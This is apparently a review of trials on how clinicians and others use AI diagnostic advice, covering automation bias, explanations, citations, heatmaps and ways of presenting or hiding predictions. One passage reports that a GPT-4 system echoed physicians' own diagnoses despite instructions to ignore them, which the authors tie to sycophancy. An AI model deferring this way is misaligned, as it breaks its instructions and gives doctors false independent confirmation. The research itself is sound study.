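| Expected response if the radiologist ignores overlap | Share of assessments | Change in error with AI, in percentage points |
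|---|---|---|
| Moves the right way, but not too far | 25.1% | −9.5 |
| Moves the right way, perhaps too far | 52.4% | +3.2 |
| Moves the wrong way | 22.5% | +4.2 |

The three changes sum to almost zero when weighted by their shares, because a large improvement in a quarter of assessments offset smaller losses in the rest.

The radiologists still show automation neglect in a version of the model that assumes they fully allowed for overlap. The weights in that version are 0.53 for the AI and 1.02 for their own information, so the AI still gets about half the weight it should, although this version fits the data less well. Some radiologists (48%) improved with AI, but neither years of experience nor accuracy without AI reliably predicted who would. In a later analysis that Agarwal and colleagues cite, radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more.

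Fear of lawsuits, which the researchers also considered, does not seem to explain the results. A radiologist worried about missing something might raise an estimate when the AI rates an abnormality as likely but refuse to lower it when the AI rates one as unlikely. Radiologists did lower their estimates when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and most of the benefit came from these cases. Paying for accuracy made no significant difference. The experiment did not otherwise give radiologists a reason to prefer one answer, so it provides little evidence about motivated reasoning.

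Agarwal and colleagues then worked out whether the AI, a radiologist, or a radiologist with the AI's prediction should decide each case. The AI alone did better than a radiologist who could see its prediction when that prediction was confident, but radiologists did better without the prediction when it was uncertain. Even if missing a disease were extremely harmful, radiologists would decide only about half of the cases involving cloudy areas in the lungs, and most of those without AI. If they could combine the evidence correctly, far more cases would go to a radiologist with AI.

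The algorithm dates from 2019 and gives only a probability for each condition. The researchers point out that the same conclusion may not hold for a language model that explains its reasoning.

### Why some trials find too much reliance and others too little

Someone who gives advice too little weight can still make an error by following it. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 55% chance that a patient has pneumonia, and she treats anyone above 50%. An AI system then labels the X-ray clear, which is ten times as likely for patients without pneumonia as for patients with it. If she gave the label its full weight, her estimate would fall to 11%. If she gives it only 26% of that weight, her estimate still falls to 40%, below her threshold, and she sends home untreated a patient who does have pneumonia.

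This would count as automation bias in a trial that counts right answers lost to wrong advice, but as automation neglect in one that measures how much weight clinicians give the advice. Radiologists may therefore have reasoned more similarly in the mammography experiment and the radiologist experiment than the results suggest.

**The rate of errors** affects which of these mistakes a trial can detect. Half of the recommendations were wrong in the Lahore trial's flawed group, just over half in the pilot study with nurses, and 30% in the mammography experiment after the first ten cases. Researchers need many errors to study how people handle them, but a system that failed this often would be unlikely to stay in use. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports another drop in accuracy after researchers gave clinicians a model with a built-in bias.

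Real systems can produce the opposite result. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women that Sánchez reviews, AI support raised the number of breast cancers detected from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Women in the AI group were no more likely to develop a cancer between screenings, which suggests that AI support did not cause radiologists to miss more cancers. A trial without planted errors shows a system's overall effect but may contain too few AI errors to show how people respond to them.

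**Trust built up beforehand** probably matters too. The mammography experiment began with ten correct suggestions, and the nurses' cases with four correct recommendations. Festor and colleagues told physicians that nobody had yet tested the system on new patients, which may be one reason they stopped so many safe doses. But trust can't explain everything. Agarwal and colleagues told radiologists that the algorithm performed as well as specialists and showed them 50 examples of its output. Only 16% thought it was inaccurate, yet as a group they gave it about a quarter of the weight it deserved.

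**Expertise** seems to protect people from wrong advice, but perhaps not by changing how they weigh it. Suppose a novice is 60% sure of a right diagnosis and an expert is 90% sure. Both receive wrong advice with a likelihood ratio of five against that diagnosis. If they both update correctly, the novice drops to 23% and gives up the diagnosis, while the expert drops to 64% and keeps it. The very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment may have resisted more errors because they had better evidence of their own. The same confidence is a problem when the expert is wrong, as with Küper's dermatologists.

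Recording participants' judgements before they see the AI's advice lets researchers see what the advice changed. The Lahore trial, the mammography experiment and the nurses' pilot study did not do this, so researchers can't tell who abandoned a right answer and who never had one. Asking for a first judgement may itself reduce reliance on the AI, so low reliance in a trial that asks for one may be partly a result of asking. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of research on language models, physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view.

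**The measure of reliance** can also change a study's conclusion. The percentages below are not directly comparable because the researchers gave participants different tasks.

| Participants | What the researchers counted | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists (Küper) | Whether a first answer changed | 10% | 86% |
| Physicians using a dermatology model (Chanda and colleagues) | Whether a first answer changed | 64% | 65% |
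| Mostly nurses (Choudhury and colleagues) | Whether they accepted the advice | 84% | 50% |
| Intensive-care physicians (Festor and colleagues) | Whether they would let the system give the dose | 71% | 83% |

The first two rows leave out cases where the person already agreed with the advice, which makes acceptance look lower.

When the answer is a number, researchers can instead measure how far people move towards the advice:

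weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates that 30% of the cells are tumour cells, sees an AI prediction of 50% and settles on 40%, the weight given to the advice is 0.5, because the estimate moved half of the distance to the prediction. Festor and colleagues also used this formula for drug doses. A physician can reject a recommendation and still let it influence their own dose. The physicians in the study would have stopped most of the dangerous recommendations, but the share of the distance they moved towards the advice did not differ significantly between safe and dangerous doses.

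A weight of 0.5 is ideal if the pathologist and the AI are equally accurate and make unrelated errors, but otherwise it may be too high or too low. If their errors are unrelated but the AI's are typically half as large, the pathologist should move 80% of the way to the AI's answer. Rosbach and colleagues describe the experts' nearly equal weighting as a sign of anchoring, but if the AI were accurate enough, the same weighting would be neglect of its advice. The weight also isn't comparable with the 0.26 for radiologists, which measures how much of the AI's evidence they used, not how far they moved towards its answer.

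*Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) argues that measures of trust, reliance and acceptance often fail to show when a system is useful to clinicians. A doctor who rejects a recommendation might still have learned something from it.

### When following wrong advice is reasonable

A doctor who follows wrong advice may have made the best decision available to her. Suppose she is right in about 75% of cases of a given kind, the system is right in about 90%, and their errors are unrelated. In 100 such cases, only the system will be right in about 22, and only the doctor in about eight. If she has no other clue about which of them is right in a particular case, she should follow the system whenever they disagree. She will then make some errors by following it, but fewer than she would make by keeping her own answers.

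The Lahore trial reversed these odds without telling the physicians. If the system is right only half the time, only the system is right in about 12 cases and only the doctor in about 38. Physicians who knew GPT-4o as a capable model had little reason to expect this. Their lower scores may partly reflect a good system suddenly getting worse, which is a real danger but not the same as a bias.

This defence depends on the doctor being unable to tell right advice from wrong. The intensive-care physicians could often tell when the error was extreme. Choudhury's participants could also tell to some extent, since they trusted wrong recommendations less. They had also received feedback showing that the system was often wrong, so by the later cases they could no longer defend accepting a recommendation by saying the system was usually right, though they could still say the recommendation looked plausible.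 Their decisions were right 66% of the time, compared with 52% if they had rejected every recommendation.

The AI's record, however good, does not excuse how the radiologists used its predictions. If they had understood the AI's accuracy and its overlap with their own reading, its predictions could not have made them less accurate on average, whether the AI was confident or unsure. They became less accurate when it was unsure, so the fault lay in how they combined the evidence.

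Ignoring a usually reliable system is harder to justify than following one. In 1,953 of Küper's cases, either the dermatologist's first answer or the system's advice was right, but not both. The system was right in 71% of these cases, but after seeing its advice, the dermatologists were right in only 32%. They may not have known how accurate the system was, but they made far more errors by keeping wrong answers than by following wrong advice.

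Taken far enough, the argument would mean removing the doctor from the decision. An August 2026 essay in the journal JAMA, which Medical Economics summarised, argues that where AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it also does better than the two together. That is plausible for narrow tasks where someone has measured both. Relying on it is riskier where the doctor knows something the system doesn't, as the radiologists did when they had the patient's history, or where the system may fail in ways that nobody has measured. A hospital that keeps a doctor in charge to catch those failures needs her to disagree at the right moments, and the system's good average record doesn't help her recognise them.

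## Whether explanations and citations help: trials

Many decision-support systems explain their advice. A system that reads X-rays may produce a heatmap, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced its answer. A language model may write out its reasoning or cite medical guidelines. Designers hope that doctors will use these explanations to check the advice and follow it only when it is sound. People may instead treat an explanation as one more reason to agree. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* uses the term "white box paradox" for the danger that a persuasive explanation makes people trust a system when its advice is wrong.

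An explanation can help a doctor catch errors only if it tends to look worse when the advice is wrong. Suppose a system's explanations seem convincing for 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. A convincing explanation has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of the advice, so the doctor should trust the advice more. If the explanations seem convincing for 90% of the wrong answers too, the ratio is 1, and a convincing explanation should not change how much she trusts the advice.

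In most trials, explanations either made people agree with the advice more often or had little effect, and they rarely helped people catch errors. The clearest exceptions are explanations that make an error easy to see.

### Citations that seem to support an answer

In August 2026, Chanda and colleagues reported how physicians used the citations from their dermatology model. The 46 physicians came from 21 countries, and each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, which gave 736 decisions. Each question had three steps:

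1. The physician answered alone.
2. The physician saw the model's answer and the passages it cited, and marked each passage as supporting the answer or not.
3. The physician kept or changed the original answer.

The researchers highlighted relevant sentences in the passages and hid the names of the guidelines and textbooks, so that physicians would judge the text rather than the source's reputation. They also told physicians to rate support separately from whether they thought the answer was right.

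Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When they disagreed with the model, their choice depended heavily on whether they thought at least one passage supported the model's answer.

| | A passage seemed to support the model | No passage did |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, physician wrong at first: adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
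| Model wrong, physician right at first: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The two figures in the bottom row are based on only 23 and 25 decisions. The 95% confidence interval is 17% to 53% for the lower figure and 79% to 100% for the higher one. The gap is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

The researchers did not assign apparent support at random, so the study can't show that it caused physicians to switch. Physicians rated the passages after seeing the model's answer, so one who was already starting to accept that answer might have read an ambiguous passage as support for it, as in a coherence shift. Physicians who knew little about a topic might also have been both more likely to see support and more likely to switch. Nobody saw the model's answers without citations, so the study can't show whether citations increased reliance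 overall or how much of the gain in accuracy came from them.

Physicians had some reason to be swayed by apparent support. Three physicians rated each of 192 questions. The model was right on 92.9% of the questions where at least two saw support, and on 65.8% of the rest. These figures imply that physicians saw support about 1.9 times as often for right answers as for wrong ones.

The table also shows that physicians would have been right more often if they had deferred to the model every time. Where they saw support, the model was right in 121 of the 144 disagreements, but the physicians ended up right in only 101. Where they saw none, the model was right in 50 of 75, and the physicians ended up right in 40. By resisting unsupported answers, they avoided 23 errors but rejected 33 right answers.

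If the physicians had deferred every time, they would still have accepted all of the model's errors, including those that came with plausible sources. Chanda and colleagues point out that a passage can discuss the right disease or drug without containing the evidence needed to establish the answer. They propose an experiment that pairs right and wrong answers with passages that prove the answer, only match its topic or contradict it. They also cite research in which citations raised non-experts' stated trust even when researchers chose them at random. That is better evidence that the mere presence of citations reassures people, although stated trust does not reliably predict what people do.

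### Heatmaps and a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations would protect clinicians from a systematically biased model. The researchers recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, with test results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease each were to be a cause.

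Each clinician diagnosed two patients without AI, three with a standard model and three with a biased one. One biased model gave every patient aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps. Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time, and the table shows how much each kind of advice changed their accuracy.

| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
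|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Heatmaps recovered about 2.3 points of the loss caused by the biased model (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may have reversed more than half of the loss or slightly increased it, but they probably did not reverse all of it.

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, these heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who understood this could have concluded that the model was responding to age. But she would have had to know what a heatmap represents, notice that the coloured area had nothing to do with pneumonia, and then diagnose the patient herself.

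Later research gives little reason to expect more from heatmaps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with a heatmap added. The gain from the heatmap was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias.

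Some trials with favourable results didn't test whether explanations help people catch the AI's errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the advice was correct. In that design, an explanation that made clinicians accept any advice they were given would produce perfect accuracy.

### Written reasoning

A language model's explanation comes in sentences, which a doctor might find easier to check than a coloured image. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans. They randomly assigned the radiologists to work without AI or to see one of three kinds of GPT-4 output.

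| GPT-4's output | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a brief reason | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning to one diagnosis | 80% | 12.2 | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that this format helps physicians spot and correct the AI's errors. The last column supports that conclusion only when the format is compared with the list, since radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with almost no explanation.

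Part of the benefit came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. Step-by-step reasoning still did better after the researchers adjusted statistically for whether the AI was right. But they found no significant benefit when they kept only the patients for whom all three formats were right or all three were wrong, a comparison that discarded many of the cases where the format could have mattered. GPT-4 made only four errors with step-by-step reasoning, five with little explanation and seven in the first entry of its lists, so the three groups were not tested on the same mistakes.

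The poor result for the lists is surprising, because naming alternatives should keep doctors from settling on one diagnosis too soon. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that doctors may see five named options as a complete set and stop thinking of others.

Better-written explanations may not help either. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports experiments in which people who saw only a prediction relied on it more when it was right than when it was wrong. Adding explanations of varying persuasiveness increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, and accuracy did not improve. Doctors may respond similarly. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite a 2023 study in which explanations from a language model made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they saw, although the explanations contained significant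 errors.

### When checking is cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offer a reason why so many explanations fail. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking advice against what they gain by it. If checking an explanation takes as much work as solving the problem, people will often just accept the advice. One way to write the gain is:

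value of checking = chance the advice is wrong × chance that checking reveals the error × cost of the error

Suppose a doctor thinks a system is wrong 10% of the time. If its explanations reveal half of its errors, she has to check 20 explanations on average to catch one error. If they reveal only a tenth, she has to check 100. A busy doctor might reasonably check the explanations in the first case but not in the second.

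The researchers tested their argument with mazes. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

The drawn route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions in small and medium mazes, which they could solve fairly easily themselves. In the largest mazes, where tracing the route was much easier than finding one, people accepted wrong suggestions less often when they saw it. Written directions ("left, up, right") contained the same information but were tedious to follow, and they worked no better than no explanation. Nobody accepted a wrong suggestion when the route turned blue after crossing a wall, but only 15 people saw this version.

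People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. Bonuses made no clear difference for the people checking company figures in Beck and colleagues' study or the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study. This may be because extra effort reliably solves a maze, while looking longer at a faint shadow may not help a radiologist identify it.

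That difference limits how far the maze results apply to medicine. A route through a wall is certainly wrong, but a heatmap over the lower lung may be in the right place even when the diagnosis is wrong, and a citation may be accurate but irrelevant. To help, an explanation has to expose the error as well as be easy to read.

Easier access to the underlying evidence does seem to make people look at it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Two documents that the AI had used were a click away in the same window, and 64% of participants opened both for every claim. The researchers contrast this with earlier studies in which only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources. Their participants had up to five minutes for each claim and little else to do, so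 a doctor on a ward might open fewer documents.

Written explanations did not significantly change how often Warren's participants used the AI's verdict, whether it was right or wrong. But participants were less likely to open all the evidence when they had an explanation (55% to 57%, depending on the type) than when they didn't (83%). Reading less caused no measurable increase in errors in this experiment. It could do more harm when an explanation misreports its sources, because the people who rely on the explanation don't check them.

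Explanations may also encourage agreement by adding material that looks like independent evidence. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with an AI that assessed each car's photographs and its technical details, then combined the two assessments. The AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments matched, so a match did not make its advice more likely to be right. When the assessments matched, showing them to participants raised acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0%, but cut rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. When they conflicted, showing them had almost no effect.

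Both assessments came from the same model, so they could share its mistakes. Participants who took agreement between them as confirmation made an error similar to signal dependence neglect, except that the overlap was between two parts of the AI's advice. A doctor could make the same error if a language model gave her a diagnosis, its reasoning and a summary of the guidelines, and she counted them as three independent reasons to believe the diagnosis.

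Mishra and colleagues also tested written explanations, which raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Rejection of wrong advice fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference that could easily be chance. Overall accuracy improved, as it does whenever people agree more often with an AI that is usually right and more accurate than they are. A hospital that measured only accuracy could wrongly conclude that the explanations had helped its doctors spot errors.

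Explanations can sometimes prompt people to reconsider. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension of radiology* found that when people and the AI had both been wrong, seeing the AI's explanation moved people towards the right answer. Experience may also matter. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a 2023 study in which less experienced clinicians gained the most from explanations and experts showed no significant gain. This fits the argument about effort, since experts can often diagnose a patient faster than they can check the AI's reasoning.

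Nobody has found an explanation format that works across tasks. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes two experiments from 2023 with opposite results. In an income prediction experiment, explanations that listed important features tended to increase over-reliance, while explanations that gave similar examples did better. In an experiment on share trading, examples produced more over-reliance than features did when the AI was confident and wrong.

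### Legal tasks

There is much less evidence from legal work. Yao (2026), in *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation*, describes a 2024 study by Chaleshtori and colleagues in which people verified legal claims with help from an AI. Highlighted words and influential examples did not consistently improve their decisions compared with seeing only the AI's prediction and stated confidence. Similarly, in Yao's experiment on news items, people ended up agreeing with wrong advice about 61% of the time, whether or not the system highlighted the words behind its prediction.

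*From Process to Evidence* (2026) cites a survey in which more than 60% of 112 responding US federal judges reported using at least one AI tool in their work, and 30% used AI for legal research. The case for giving judges explanations of AI output rests mainly on argument. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026) presents explanations as a promising remedy for over-reliance but acknowledges that the field lacks standard criteria for evaluating them.

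*Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) proposes that a system should set out claims, reasons and exceptions, as the parties to a dispute do, so that people can challenge each step. If the theory of Vasconcelos and colleagues is right, this could work well when a judge can settle a point quickly, for instance by opening a cited case to check the system's description of it. It would help less when the dispute is about how much weight a precedent deserves. Listing the steps would also give a judge who dislikes the conclusion more points to object to.

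### When the reader prefers an answer

Suppose the wards are full and a doctor wants to send her patient home. The AI system labels his X-ray clear and cites a guideline saying that a clear X-ray makes pneumonia unlikely. She accepts this without checking whether the guideline covers patients who, like him, fell ill only yesterday. If the system had flagged the X-ray instead, she might have noticed that the heatmap explaining the result spilled onto the collarbone, and dismissed the finding. It is reasonable to consider both the citation and the stray colour, but her reasoning is motivated if she looks for faults only when the advice is unwelcome.

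Under Kunda's theory, motivated readers need a justification for accepting advice. A citation could provide one, and a flaw in the explanation could justify rejecting the advice. Readers may use citations and explanations more often to reject advice than to accept it, since Engel and Glöckner's student advocates mainly marked down the other side's evidence. That experiment didn't involve AI advice, so applying its result to AI explanations is a guess.

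Explanations that make an AI's errors obvious may reduce motivated reasoning as well as over-reliance, because they leave readers less room to argue for the answer they prefer. A maze route that passes through a wall is plainly wrong, whereas a vague heatmap is open to interpretation. However, the maze experiments measured only over-reliance.

The trials of explanations described here gave participants no reason to want one answer over another. Their closest measurements to motivated reasoning concern trust. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, people who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations more and the underlying evidence less. Both correlations were small (0.26 and −0.29) and are consistent with ordinary reasoning, since someone with good grounds to trust a source has less need to check it. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*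 cites research that describes confirmation bias as a risk of giving clinicians explanations, along with benefits such as help with ambiguous cases.

Doctors may also want an explanation for reasons unrelated to the diagnosis. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025) argues that physicians may need to know how accepting or rejecting advice would protect them from lawsuits. A doctor who fears blame might follow advice that has a citation because she could point to the citation later, even if it did not change her estimate.

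Researchers could measure these effects by randomly assigning people a side, as Engel and Glöckner did, and varying whether the AI's advice favors that side, is correct, and comes with an explanation. If people use explanations to justify the side they already favor, explanations should raise acceptance of welcome advice more than of unwelcome advice. If people instead look for flaws in explanations they dislike, adding an explanation should lower acceptance of unwelcome advice. Asking participants for a probability as well as a decision would show which of them the explanation had persuaded and which only wanted a reason to cite.

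## Changing when and how advice is shown: trials

Designers can change when a doctor sees advice, whether she sees it at all, or what warning comes with it, instead of adding an explanation. Several trials have found that such changes make people more accurate. The trials provide much less evidence about motivated reasoning, which may need a different remedy. A doctor who gives every flag too much weight needs a reason to doubt the flags, but one who believes flags only when the wards have free beds needs something that makes her treat welcome and unwelcome flags alike.

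### A traffic light for doubtful advice

In June 2026, the Lahore team that had planted errors in ChatGPT's advice reported a test of one remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. A randomly chosen group also saw two cues with the recommendations.

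One cue was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test questions. The other was a red, orange or green light that rated the specific recommendation. According to the trial's registered plan, three language models (GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) each rated their confidence in the recommendation. The light was red if their average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange in between.

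Qazi and colleagues report that physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Nobody saw only one cue, so the trial can't show which one helped. The cues should work differently, because a figure for average accuracy gives a physician the same reason to doubt every recommendation, while the light varies from case to case and can help her tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

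A warning light would probably be less useful in a hospital than in this trial, because fewer recommendations would be wrong. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If half of all recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, 89% of red lights mark a real error. If one in ten is wrong, 47% of red lights do. Doctors who find that most red lights are false alarms may start to ignore them.

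The planted errors may also have been unusually easy for the models to catch. One of the three raters was GPT-5.1, which had also supplied the advice. It might detect an error that researchers had inserted but miss one of its own, and the other two models might miss some of the same errors. People could then take a green light as independent confirmation when it partly repeated GPT-5.1's original judgement, a mistake known as signal dependence neglect.

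### Who answers first

*Cognitive forcing* makes people think about a case before they see the AI's advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a version in which the user gets the same information as the system and must make a prediction before seeing the system's answer.

Whether a doctor sees advice before or after examining the patient may affect her judgment, although under Bayes' rule the order makes no difference. If she sees "80% chance of pneumonia" first, she may start from that number and adjust too little for what she then finds. Writing down her own estimate first, say 30%, gives her a starting point that the advice has not influenced, but it also gives her an answer to defend. By the time she sees the advice, she may have decided that the crackle in the patient's lung was nothing, as people do in a coherence shift, and so have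 less reason to take a flag seriously. Küper's dermatologists answered before seeing the advice, and when their first answer was wrong, they adopted correct advice only 10% of the time.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared showing AI advice before and after 70 US physicians gave their own answers. The researchers instructed a version of GPT-4 to work with a doctor on a diagnosis. In one group, physicians saw the AI's diagnoses and its suggestions for next steps before giving their own. In the other, they answered first, pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and then kept or revised them. Both groups could also see a table that compared the two sets of diagnoses and criticised each one.

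| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians before seeing AI advice | 75% |
| Physicians who answered first, after AI advice | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's answer first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance (confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). But on the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher (confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

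This doesn't show that seeing advice first is safer, because the AI was usually better than the unaided physicians, and an order that made them defer to it more would tend to raise their scores. Everett and colleagues did not deliberately add errors to the AI's advice, so they did not test which order protects physicians from bad advice. Among physicians who answered first, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose after AI advice in 52 cases and fell in 12.

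In the trial, the physician's answers also sometimes influenced the AI, even though it had been instructed to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had answered first, compared with 3% when the AI had. Everett and colleagues connect this to sycophancy.

A doctor who sees such a list may think a second opinion has confirmed hers, when the system has partly repeated her own. Designers could get an independent answer by withholding the doctor's diagnosis from the system until it has produced its own. She could still record her judgement first.

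### Suggestions before the first hypothesis

A system can also help before the doctor has a diagnosis to defend. *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* (Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues, 2014) tested this with 297 family doctors in England. Each doctor diagnosed nine simulated patients online, starting with a short description and then asking for more information. In every case, a condition more common than the correct diagnosis could explain some of the patient's symptoms.

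The researchers randomly assigned the doctors to one of three conditions:

- The control group had no suggestions and diagnosed 63% of patients correctly.
- The early group saw a list of possible diagnoses, 17 on average, before asking any questions. They were right 69% of the time.
- The late group gave a diagnosis first and then saw a list of alternatives that their questions had not ruled out. They could ask more questions and change their answer, and were right 65% of the time.

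Only the early group did significantly better than the control group. The researchers did not report a direct test of early against late lists, so the four-point gap between them is weaker evidence that timing matters.

*Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system* (Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues, 2017) then tested early lists of possible diagnoses in a mock surgery with actors as patients. Thirty-four doctors each saw six patients without the system and, on a later day, six others with it. Their accuracy rose from 49.5% to 58.3%. Consultations took about 40 seconds longer and doctors ordered slightly more tests, but neither difference was statistically significant. Doctors always used the system second, so practice could have contributed to the gain, although they did not improve during either session.

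AI systems can make suggestions as a consultation unfolds. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians' top-three diagnostic accuracy was about 75% with AI help and 62% without it, after statistical adjustment. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a language model's explanations may work best early on.

Yet in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who saw a list of five diagnoses often followed a wrong one. The lists given to family doctors in 2014 may have worked better because, unlike the radiologists' lists, they were in random order and always contained the right diagnosis. The random order meant that no diagnosis seemed to be recommended over the others. A list that omitted the right diagnosis might do harm by making the doctor think she had considered everything.

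In *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues (2022) ran three experiments to find out why early lists help. They expected the lists to make doctors less certain of their first idea, and so more willing to look for other evidence and judge it fairly. They found no clear and consistent effect of this kind.

In one experiment, 194 family doctors gave a first diagnosis and then read ambiguous new information, with or without seeing a list of possible diagnoses in between. Doctors changed their diagnosis 50% of the time with a list and 47% without one, a difference that could easily be chance. But the list appeared after they had typed a diagnosis, so the experiment did not test showing a list before doctors had a first idea. Early lists may work more simply, by reminding doctors of a disease they would not have thought of.

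Confidence had a stronger effect than the lists. Doctors who were surer of their first diagnosis searched less, evaluated new information with more bias and changed their minds less often. Searching less is reasonable when a doctor already has good evidence, but biased evaluation is harder to defend. Kourtidis and colleagues also warn that a doctor who finds her own diagnosis on the list may take this as confirmation. It may be there only because the list covers nearly everything that could cause the symptoms.

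### Hiding predictions that are probably wrong

A system that can detect its doubtful predictions could hide them. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 US clinicians, who decided how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure. Patients could have one or more of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, or none of them, and the AI scored each condition separately.

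Each clinician treated three patients without AI and six with it. For half of those six, at least one of the AI's predictions was potentially harmful. A randomly chosen group saw all the predictions. The others saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the harmful ones. The table covers only the conditions for which the researchers had marked a prediction as harmful.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions hidden |
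|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients without the condition who got treatment for it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Patients with the condition who did not get treatment for it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the predictions removed almost all of the needless treatment they had caused. But clinicians still missed necessary treatment about as often as when they saw the bad advice, and more often than when they had no AI. Missed treatment could be the more dangerous error, since untreated respiratory failure may do more harm than an unnecessary drug.

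If clinicians had treated the message as an absence of advice, their decisions should have matched those they made without AI. Some may have read it as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, although everyone in this group had to tick a box confirming that it did not mean this. The predictions still on screen may also have drawn attention away from the hidden ones. For example, if the system shows that heart failure is likely and defers on pneumonia, a doctor may decide that heart failure explains all the symptoms.

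Clinicians who had used decision-support systems before missed slightly more cases than they did without AI (2 points), while the others missed many more (13 points). Experience might teach people what the message means. But the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians, and the researchers did not test the difference between the two groups for statistical significance.

Hiding predictions would probably work less well in practice. Jabbour and colleagues used the patients' true diagnoses to decide what to hide, and also hid a few correct predictions to make the test more realistic. A real system has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong, and would still show any wrong predictions it rated as likely to be correct.

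Another option is to show AI help only when clinicians are unsure, a proposal by Pranav Rajpurkar described in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. Because the choice would depend on the clinician's uncertainty, clinicians could infer nothing from a hidden prediction about what the system had found. But a clinician who was confident and wrong would get no help.

### Keeping the two judgements apart

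All of these designs leave the doctor to decide how much weight to give the advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a rule they call a hybrid confirmation tree, which removes this step. A person and an AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; if not, a second person who has seen neither answer decides.

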